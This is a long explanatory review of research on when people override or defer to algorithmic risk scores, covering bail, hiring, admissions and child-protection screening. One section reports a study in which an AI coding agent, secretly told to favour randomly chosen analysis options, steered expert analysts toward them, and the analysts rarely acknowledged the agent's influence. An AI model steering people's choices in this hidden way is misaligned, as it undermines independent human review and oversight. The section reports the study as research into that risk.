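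The other 10 percent of judges, who were more accurate than the algorithm and generally fairer, are the best evidence in this study that overrides can add knowledge. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the estimate has a standard error of six points and is nearly compatible with no judge beating the algorithm. It also relies on the assumption that judges' true performance follows a bell curve, which always implies that some judges in the tail beat the algorithm. A method without that assumption put the share at 8 percent.

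The judges do seem to differ in skill. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose earlier cases predicted that they would do one point worse than the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse, on average, in their later cases. A court would still struggle to let only its best judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

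Every judge in the study saw the score, so the study can't show whether seeing it helped them. They may have done better with the score than they would have without it, but still worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

To look for explanations, Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90 percent probability of being worse than the algorithm, and the rest as high-skill. The high-skill group is wider than the 10 percent and may include judges who were no better than the algorithm. Misconduct was 3.5 points above the algorithm's rate in the low-skill group and 1.5 points below it in the high-skill group. Those averages imply that the high-skill judges heard roughly a fifth of the cases. Some of the gap between the groups is probably luck, because the researchers sorted the judges by their estimated results.

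The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded facts. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole than other people with the same score. Experience, race, gender, political party and legal training didn't reliably predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so one result that strong could easily be chance.

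The high-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information outside the algorithm's inputs. Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from those inputs, then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judges had decided as their model predicted. The two models performed about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

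In New York, a model of the judges outperformed the judges themselves, which suggested that their departures from habit contained more noise (ε) than useful private information (U). The same seems true of the low-skill judges here, but the high-skill judges' departures seem to have contained more useful information than noise.

Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release people whose printed reports showed an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or with an aggravating factor on their report, and both of those facts did predict misconduct.

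These habits explain only a little of the low-skill judges' poor results. The judges' predictable use of the algorithm's inputs accounted for 0.7 of the 3.5 extra points of misconduct, and including the other facts in the report raised this to 1.0. The remaining 2.5 points came from decisions that didn't follow any pattern the researchers could model. Teaching judges to ignore an out-of-state address would probably help only slightly.

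Angelova and colleagues found one source of noise. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. In the four shifts after such a case, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, even though a different judge had usually released the arrested person and the case had almost no bearing on the later defendants' risk.

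After a violent case, release rates fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and hardly changed among high-skill judges. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the low-skill judges' release rate at its lowest two shifts after the case, about 12 points below normal. The difference between the groups is less certain than the overall fall because each group's estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points.

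Nearly all of the reaction affected non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by ten percentage points, compared with less than one point for white defendants. Something irrelevant to these cases caused this disparity, which lasted a few shifts. The judges mostly reacted by detaining people the algorithm had cleared for release, and the misconduct rate did not detectably fall.

Angelova and colleagues also asked 28 of the judges to rate how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to require money for release. High-skill judges said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. These answers are only suggestive, because few judges took part and they were describing themselves, but they fit the release conditions each group set. Low-skill judges were about ten percentage points more likely to set money bail, while high-skill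 judges were more likely to order supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, or no contact with a victim.

Those conditions make it harder to say what the high-skill judges were good at. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders more of either will see less misconduct among the people she releases, even if she predicts no better than her colleagues. Comparing judges with the algorithm can't separate the effect of choosing the right people to release from the effect of helping them afterward.

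Judges also override for reasons that have little to do with the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made judges override less often, but misconduct rates changed little, so their decisions didn't noticeably improve.

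### Managers who hired against a test

Hiring offers another way to tell knowledge from error, without estimating how rejected applicants would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms filling similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the rating and were encouraged to use it, but could hire whomever they preferred.

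Hoffman and colleagues judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because workers spent several weeks in paid training and the median worker left after 99 days. Locations introduced the test at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it while adjusting for location and date. The test gave managers useful information, since people hired with it stayed about 25 percent longer. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, which summarizes an earlier draft, put the gain at about 15 percent.

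Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager went against the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of jobs.

For example, suppose four green and two yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. She has hired the yellow over two greens, which counts as two exceptions. The most she could have made is six, by hiring both yellows and only one green, because each yellow would then have been hired over three greens. Her exception rate is therefore two sixths, or 33 percent. The average in the data was 22 percent, and some managers consistently made more exceptions than others.

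In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a manager cares partly about how good the worker will be for the firm and partly about something else, such as a shared interest or a mistaken impression from the interview. She will make more exceptions if she gives more weight to the irrelevant factor or if she has better private information, so a high exception rate could reflect either.

If managers overrode the test only when they knew better, those who did so most often should be the best informed, and their hires should stay longer. If managers often overrode it out of bias or error, the hires of those who did so most often should leave sooner.

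Managers who made exceptions more often hired people who left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location and adjusted for their applicants' test scores. In the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions were not associated with higher output, so managers don't seem to have been choosing people who worked faster but left earlier. The published version, *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), concludes that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, "not only because they have superior private information". Some exceptions may therefore have been good ones that were outweighed by the others.

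The main weakness is that the data show who was hired but not who was offered a job. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, she would seem to have overruled the test. An unpleasant workplace might have both more refusals and shorter job tenure, so apparent overrides would correlate with shorter tenure even if managers made no errors. Comparing managers at the same location reduces this problem but may not remove it, because overrides were not randomly assigned.

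A high override rate was a bad sign in these firms, but the bail judges' skill had no significant relationship with how often they overrode the algorithm. A court that only counted overrides would therefore learn little about which judges were making mistakes.

Angelova and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that departures from guidelines may reflect either error or knowledge. In one study, doctors often departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and most of these departures had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment. In another, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more. There is also evidence that child protection workers were more likely to override scores that had been calculated wrongly.

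### Why Dane County came out differently

In the mid-Atlantic city, the score alone did better than most judges who could override it. In Dane County, automatically following the PSA recommendation would have produced more false positives than the judge's own decisions, with no clear benefit to offset them.

The two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues matched the algorithm's release rate to each judge's, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's fixed recommendation, which called for cash bail considerably more often than the judge imposed it.

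A formula can rank people better than a judge and still lose to her under a harsh threshold. In this invented example, 25 of 100 defendants would offend if released:

| | Detained | Wrongly detained | Released and offended | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Formula at its own threshold | 36 | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| Formula at the judge's rate | 25 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The formula makes fewer errors than the judge when both detain 25 people, but more when it detains 36. If the two kinds of error count equally, detaining anyone with less than a 50 percent risk raises the expected number of errors. Releasing all 100 defendants would produce 25 errors, fewer than any row in the table. This measure therefore puts a formula that recommends detaining more people at a disadvantage, however well it ranks them, unless the extra people it detains are very risky.

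The mid-Atlantic algorithm would have released 84.5 percent of defendants and the judges released 83 percent, so a difference in harshness could hardly have affected the result, even if the researchers had used the fixed recommendation. In Dane County, harshness probably mattered a good deal, because the formula was clearly worse only on false positives, which a harsher rule tends to increase. But it doesn't follow that the PSA would have beaten the judge if it had been only as harsh as she was.

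The Dane County results also do not show that the judge's overrides added knowledge. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the formula recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond, and concluded that the judge's overrides were not necessarily correct. The judge may have done better than the formula mostly by being less harsh.

The results may also differ because some scores predict better than others, though this is harder to establish. The mid-Atlantic city developed its own tool, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. When Angelova and colleagues gave the same inputs to a machine learning model, misconduct fell by only another 0.4 percentage points. In Dane County, by contrast, people with high PSA scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores.

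However, the mid-Atlantic score was only modestly better than chance. Releasing everyone it cleared would have led to an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 percent, compared with 14.7 percent if people had been selected by lottery. About half of the score's advantage over the judges came from the judges doing worse than chance.

The reasons they did so badly are mostly conjecture. They usually decided from a printed report before hearing from anyone, whereas the Dane County judge had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard more from the lawyers. These sources may have given that judge more useful private information, but they also created more opportunities for noise.

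The number of judges matters too. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe one judge deciding with and without the advice, while the mid-Atlantic study covered 62 judges. If one judge in ten can beat a score, it isn't surprising to find a court where the judge does. Because the Dane County result comes from a single judge, it is weak evidence about how judges in general would compare with the PSA.

Researchers could use the Dane County data to compare the PSA with the judge at the judge's own rate of cash bail. But the more lenient formula would release more people whose behaviour nobody observed, so the range of possible results might well be too wide to show whether the judge or the formula did better.

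## When do people defer to a score, and do they treat groups alike?

A judge plans to release a man charged with theft. A court officer then tells her that his risk score is high, and she sets money bail instead. She may think he is more likely to miss court than she had thought. She may think he is as risky as before, but expect more blame if she releases someone with a high score and he misses court. Or hearing the score may have made her care more about missed court dates and less about the job he will lose in jail.

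A judge might follow a score because it changes her estimate of the risk, because it shifts blame, or because it makes risk seem more important. The court's records would look the same in all three cases, because they show only that she saw a score and followed it. But her forecasts can become more accurate only if her estimate changes. In the other two cases, the score changes how much risk the court accepts, possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

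### How far an estimate moves

Psychologists measure a change in someone's estimate with the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who estimates a defendant's risk at 30 percent, sees a score of 60 percent and settles on 45 percent has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the score, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. The measure is undefined if the advice matches the initial estimate.

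A weight of 0.5 may sound like a sensible compromise, but the best weight depends on how accurate the person and the algorithm are. If both are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate blend uses

best weight on advice = person's average squared error ÷ (person's + algorithm's average squared error)

Suppose a judge's estimates are typically 20 points out and the algorithm's are 10 points out. The best weight for the algorithm's estimate is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8, and the blended estimate will typically be about 9 points out, slightly better than the algorithm alone. With a weight of 0.5, she would be about 11 points out, which is worse than copying the score. Real judges and algorithms probably share some errors because both rely on the same criminal record, and shared errors reduce the gain from blending.

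The average weight judges give a score doesn't show how much they differ. If half the judges in a court ignore the score and the other half copy it, the average is 0.5, the same as if every judge had settled halfway between their own judgment and the score. The average also doesn't show whether judges give the score more weight when it is right.

The measure requires an estimate made before the person saw the advice, and courts rarely have one. Judges usually see the score while they are still deciding, which allows anchoring, where a number seen first pulls a person's own estimate towards it. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent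 among those who saw 65.

The wheel contained no information about Africa, so any influence it had on people's estimates was error. A judge who moves towards a risk score may be learning something, because the score does contain information. But some of the movement may happen only because the judge has seen a number, as with the wheel, and that part would occur even if a clerk had added up the points wrongly.

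Something like this seems to happen in real courts. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl of sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence after officials fill in a worksheet. Officials sometimes miscalculated, and recommendations that were too high or too low as a result still affected the sentences judges gave. This was automation bias only if the judges had reason to notice the mistake. They may also have stayed close to the official recommendation because it felt safer, without the wrong figure changing what they thought of the defendant.

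### Cover for mistakes in Kentucky

Albright's own study examines that possibility, using a reform in Kentucky that gave judges a new recommendation based on risk scores they already had. A pretrial officer interviewed each arrested person, added up points on 12 questions and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven of the 24 possible points, and no other answer added more than three. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk level was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the number of points.

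In June 2011 a state law began recommending release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for everyone at a low or moderate level. It made no recommendation for people at a high level. The formula stayed the same. A judge who wanted to require money bail anyway only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had given lenient bail in only 32 percent. To match the judges' existing practice, the state would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4. Legislators chose the cutoff of 14 because they wanted fewer people in jail.

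If recommendations influence judges only by telling them about risk, this one should have had no effect, because they could already hear the risk level. Albright's model shows why it might have an effect anyway. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant misbehaves after lenient bail, and *M* the cost to the judge, mostly in reputation, if he does. Let *q* be the chance that a defendant given money bail stays in jail, and *J* the cost to the judge of having jailed him. She prefers lenient bail when

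*p* × *M* < *q* × *J*, or equivalently *p* < (*q* × *J*) ÷ *M*

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the highest risk she will accept. In an invented example, *q* is 0.5, *J* is 2 and *M* is 5, so she gives lenient bail to anyone whose risk is below 20 percent. A recommendation of lenient bail lets her share the blame with the legislature, which lowers *M* to 4 and raises her limit to 25 percent. She now releases people with a risk of 22 or 24 percent without requiring money, although her estimate of their risk has not changed.

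In the model, judges are not blamed when money bail turns out badly. If a defendant pays and then commits a crime, the judge's strictness looks justified, and if he stays in jail, no one can see whether that was a mistake. Judges therefore have an incentive to be harsher than they otherwise would be, which a lenient recommendation partly offsets.

After the law took effect, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk cases, from a starting point of 31 percent. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cutoff. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. But the group below the cutoff also had a milder label and fewer earlier felony convictions, and it had already been 6.5 points more likely to get lenient bail before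 the law. The difference between these gaps is 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of people with a score of 14 got lenient bail, so the effect is a relative increase of about 40 percent.

This estimate may still be too high. The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which they could previously leave out, so some judges may have started hearing it at the same time as the recommendation. Albright used the line between low and moderate risk to estimate how often that happened, because people on both sides of it got the same recommendation. Being labeled low rather than moderate risk had an effect of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

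Lenient bail also became more common after the law for people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, though a judge hardly needs a score to know that they are low-risk. Their rate rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Both results fit the idea that the recommendation protected judges from blame, and so do anecdotes from other places. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York City routinely explained in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Conversely, after a man released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, critics of the district attorney pointed out that the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

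The evidence doesn't quite establish that cover was the reason. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and a judge might follow it because she thinks elected lawmakers should decide how much risk the public accepts. If so, the figures would be the same, but a recommendation from a software company, with no law behind it, might have less effect. The estimates for the period before the law are also imprecise, because the data span less than three months.

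Judges still departed from the recommendation most of the time. According to the American Constitution Society brief, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom Kentucky released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent after the reform. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 37 points. The four-point increase is much smaller than Albright's 15, perhaps partly because the two figures measure different things. A defendant who would have paid money bail gets out either way, so giving him lenient bail raises Albright's figure but not the number of people released.

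A county that introduces a score and a recommendation together may therefore change both how strict its judges are and whom they release. The maker of the hospital score described earlier defended it by saying that doctors also considered many other facts. Albright replies that Kentucky judges also had many other facts, and the recommendation still influenced their decisions.

### When risk starts to count for more

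A score without a recommendation may also change what people want. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* by asking 2,140 lay people to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans. Both decisions involve a tradeoff. Detention may prevent a crime but takes away the defendant's freedom, and refusing a loan avoids a default but leaves someone without help.

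In the loan task, seeing a risk assessment made people more cautious at any given level of perceived risk, which reduced aid by 8.3 percent. In the pretrial task, seeing one made their decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk. Green and Chen estimated that this increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent.

A steeper response could do that even if people treat everyone with the same perceived risk alike. In an invented example, a court hears equal numbers of defendants from two groups, whose average risks are 25 and 35 percent. Without a score, the judge's chance of detaining someone is half the person's risk plus 10 percentage points. With a score, it is the person's full risk minus 5 percentage points.

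| | Lower-risk group detained | Higher-risk group detained | All detained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 22.5% | 27.5% | 25% | 5 points |
| With the score | 20% | 30% | 25% | 10 points |

The court detains as many people as before, and two defendants with equal risk still have equal chances of detention. But the gap in detention rates between the groups has doubled, because differences in risk now have twice the effect on detention.

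Whether that is a fault depends on what the law requires. In the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so they arguably should pay more attention to risk. A loan programme meant to help people in need has another aim, and an aid that makes officials forget that aim does harm even if every prediction improves. Measuring only the accuracy of the predictions would not reveal this harm.

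Green and Chen's participants were not judges or loan officers, and their answers did not affect real defendants or applicants. Someone who decides bail cases every day presumably thinks about risk already, so a score may do less to make them think about it.

### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have found that people sometimes distrust algorithms and sometimes prefer them, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes as two opposing tendencies. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, then asked all participants to stake a bonus on either the algorithm's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019)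 found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

The findings are compatible because the conditions differed. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another adviser's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

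A bail judge meets most of the conditions for aversion. She is experienced, and the alternative to the score is her own opinion. She also sees a one-sided sample of the formula's mistakes, since she may hear about a bad release but never about a needless detention. This could be one reason Virginia's judges came to use their score less, though weak predictions could also explain it.

Experts can still defer too much. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate.

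Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary respect for advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction along with signs that it might be wrong. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, both in the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and in the two smaller ones. This doesn't mean that they deferred the right amount to either.

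### Admissions officers who ignored the number

Lee and colleagues tested deference among professionals making real decisions. A highly selective American university had stopped requiring test scores, and its admissions officers were reading more applications with less information. To help them, the university showed a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. Officers could use the score to decide which applications to read first, but the university did not automatically admit or reject anyone based on it.

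Lee and colleagues built two models that were about equally accurate, one trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score to show the officers. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, so for these applicants chance determined whether officers saw the higher or lower score. This design avoided deliberately showing officers a worse score than an applicant deserved, which would have been unethical.

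Showing the higher of the two models' scores raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. Among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had the best chance of admission, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The university admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants when officers saw the lower score. The estimate has a standard error of 0.33 percentage points, so the true effect could be as high as about 1.1 points, more than a quarter of that rate. The two scores also differed by only 1.5 steps on average across all applicants. Officers saw a score on every application, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without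 scores.

The officers had little reason to defer to the models, which had learned from the university's own past decisions and so mostly predicted what officers would think. The officers also had recommendation letters and school reports, which the models lacked. Lee and colleagues mention a randomized trial at Georgia State University in which advisers received algorithmic alerts about students. Researchers there estimated that advisers had plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to target about two thirds of their interventions.

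### Analysts who followed a coin flip

A trial by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a very different result. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who analyse data for a living to work for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The participants had to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending the programme.

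*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts had to make, each between two defensible options. They could measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and compare farms using either of two statistical methods. They could also count all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and weight farms equally or by how much they produced.

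For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. An instruction hidden from the analysts told the agent to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence.

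Many of the analysts probably had no opinion to give up. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that in 77 percent of the decisions, the analyst saw the agent's preference before taking a position. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who did have a view also deferred, switching 60 percent of the time when the agent's preference differed from theirs.

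The agent was also randomly assigned to favour expanding or ending the programme, which had a smaller and statistically insignificant effect on the final recommendation. Its influence on the earlier choices seems to have mattered more. In an unplanned analysis by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the options assigned to the agent by coin flip correctly predicted 82 percent of final recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time.

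Most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments but only 15 percent mentioned the agent, so an employer would have learned very little by asking them how much they had relied on AI.

This was deference but not automation bias, because both options were reasonable and nobody had reason to think they were choosing wrongly. It still matters to anyone who relies on human review for an independent opinion. An agent with no assigned preference is not neutral either. When the researchers ran one without instructions, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs, so analysts who all used it might make the same choices without noticing.

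The trial was small and used invented data, and the researchers told the agent to take sides. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience, while the admissions officers were working in their own field on files they knew how to read. The officers saw a score with no argument for it, whereas the analysts got a preference and reasons for it from an agent that was also doing most of the work. Any of these differences could explain why one group deferred and the other didn't. A conversational agent that explains itself may well be harder to resist than the printed scores in most of the court studies, but no experiment described here compares the two directly.

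### Equal scores, unequal responses

People may also follow the same advice more often for one group than for another. In a 2024 draft of the Kentucky study, Albright found that lenient recommendations helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical risk scores. According to Albright's slides, if judges had followed the recommendations automatically, 94.8 percent of white defendants and 91.5 percent of Black defendants would have received lenient bail, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. In practice, 46 percent of white defendants and 36.7 percent of Black defendants did, a gap of 9.3 points. Some of that gap may predate the recommendations, but the gap between people with identical scores grew after judges started receiving recommendations.

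Megan Stevenson, who studied the same reform, offered one explanation to The Intercept (2020): judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. If so, individual judges were treating Black and white defendants unequally.

Albright's draft found that most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation for defendants of any race. When the Black share of a judge's caseload was 10 percentage points higher, the judge's response to the recommendation was 3.8 points smaller, a drop equal to about a quarter of the average effect. The judge's own race and experience, local elections and the crime rate don't seem to explain this. Albright says the recommendation may provide less political cover in racially mixed places, but calls the evidence suggestive.

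In an invented example, two judges in different counties each hear 100 defendants, all with the same moderate score. The first judge hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Both judges give lenient bail to 30 percent of each group. After the state recommends lenient bail, the first judge raises her rate for both groups to 50 percent, and the second raises hers to 35 percent.

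| | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants given lenient bail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0 |
| After the recommendation | 47 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 9 |

Both groups are better off, and neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently, so an audit of either courtroom would find no disparity. But across the state, Black defendants are now nine percentage points less likely to get lenient bail than white defendants with the same score. If their true risks are also the same, the disparity is unwarranted, and a court that looks only for prejudiced judges could miss it.

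Experiments can show whether a person responds differently to the same advice depending on who the case is about, because researchers can change that detail and keep the advice fixed. In an earlier study, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people to predict defendants' risk with or without a risk assessment. Seeing the assessment led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. As in the later experiment, the participants were recruited for the task and had no legal training.

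In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked 340 judges to read about a hypothetical defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively well off. Some of the judges also received a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the richer defendant and more likely to imprison the poorer one, although the information was the same for both defendants.

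One possible reason is that judges who saw no assessment treated poverty as grounds for mercy, while the assessment led other judges to see it as a sign of future crime. Risk would again have started to count for more, but only when the defendant was poor. The result carries more weight than one from lay people, but the judges knew the case was not real, their sentences had no consequences, and they heard no arguments from lawyers.

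Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily because it matches a stereotype about the group. They found it in their second Dutch experiment (904 participants), where it was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert as when it came from an algorithm. The algorithm therefore neither created nor removed this tendency, and advice that was equally accurate for both groups would still have led to unequal decisions.

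The civil servants in their third experiment did not show the pattern. They took part soon after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, training or publicity may be able to reduce the uneven use of advice. But the scandal may also have made officials unusually careful about how they answered a survey.

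In the admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues found no sign that officers responded to the score differently across demographic groups. The effect of a higher score was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero in every group they examined, including under-represented minorities and applicants who were the first in their family to go to college. But the officers hardly responded to the score for anyone, so there was little response that could differ between groups.

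## What happened when child protection workers were given a score?

American child protection agencies receive roughly four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect. They can't visit every family, so workers choose which reports to investigate, using the caller's account and whatever the records show. A child may be injured or killed if they miss a serious case, but a needless investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for the family.

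Scores did little measurable good in the courts described earlier. The most encouraging field evidence for an aid that leaves people the final say comes from a child protection agency in Colorado.

### Twenty minutes per family

In one of Colorado's largest counties, three or four teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to review new reports. One member reads out the allegation, others look up the family's history, and someone types notes. The team talks until it reaches a unanimous decision, which takes about 20 minutes on average. Teams investigate about 30 percent of reports, and many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

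*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomized trial in this county from November 2020 to March 2022. After hearing the allegation, the team could look up a risk score for each child in roughly half of the households, which were chosen at random. A household kept its assignment if somebody reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and ranked children by the predicted chance that the agency would place them in foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The AUC was 0.76, a little better than the pretrial tools described earlier. The formula mainly used the family's past contact with the agency and did not use race. It also left out the new allegation, because the state's servers did not hold that text. Workers could already look up nearly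 everything in the formula, so the score mostly saved them from adding up a family's history themselves.

Managers encouraged teams to check the score but did not require them to, and no score triggered an investigation automatically. Teams wrote the score down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

Having the score did not change how many children the teams investigated. Yet children in the score group later had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. Grimon and Mills also built a harm index from six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group. Children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard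 deviations higher than other children, so the improvement was about a ninth of that gap.

This evidence is good but not overwhelming. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 4.6 percent of the time for the index and 6.8 percent of the time for injuries. Researchers usually want this figure, called the p-value, to be below 5 percent. Grimon and Mills had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results, although counting each visit only once gave a p-value of 10 percent. All six kinds of visit became less common. The share of children with extremely high harm also fell, from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison.

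A coding error also disturbed the random assignment. Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children whose original group had been overwritten, and another 80 moved from the control group to the score group during the trial. Under the least favourable assumption about those 80, the fall in the index shrinks to 0.04 and is no longer statistically significant.

The benefit was about the same for children reported in each of the first three quarters of the trial, whereas in Travis County it seems to have faded within weeks. There was no benefit for children reported in the last quarter, but their hospital records covered only a few months.

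### What the teams did with the score

The teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate with or without the score. The score must therefore have helped them choose in some way other than by leading them to investigate more high-scoring children.

The best evidence that the score helped teams choose whom to investigate comes from the children who were not investigated. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the score group than in the control group, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Random assignment gave both groups the same mix of children, and an investigation could not have protected children who never had one. The difference therefore suggests that teams with the score passed over safer children. Investigators, who normally did not know the scores, also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in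 the score group, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

Grimon and Mills think the score let the team get through a family's history quickly and pay more attention to what the score didn't cover, such as the new allegation and recent changes at home. They looked for signs of this in the discussion notes. When the team had the score, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, up from 59 percent. They were also 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", up from 65 percent.

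These changes are small, and the researchers chose the words with their explanation in mind. They also trained a model to predict whether a team had the score based on the topics in the notes, but its AUC was only about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

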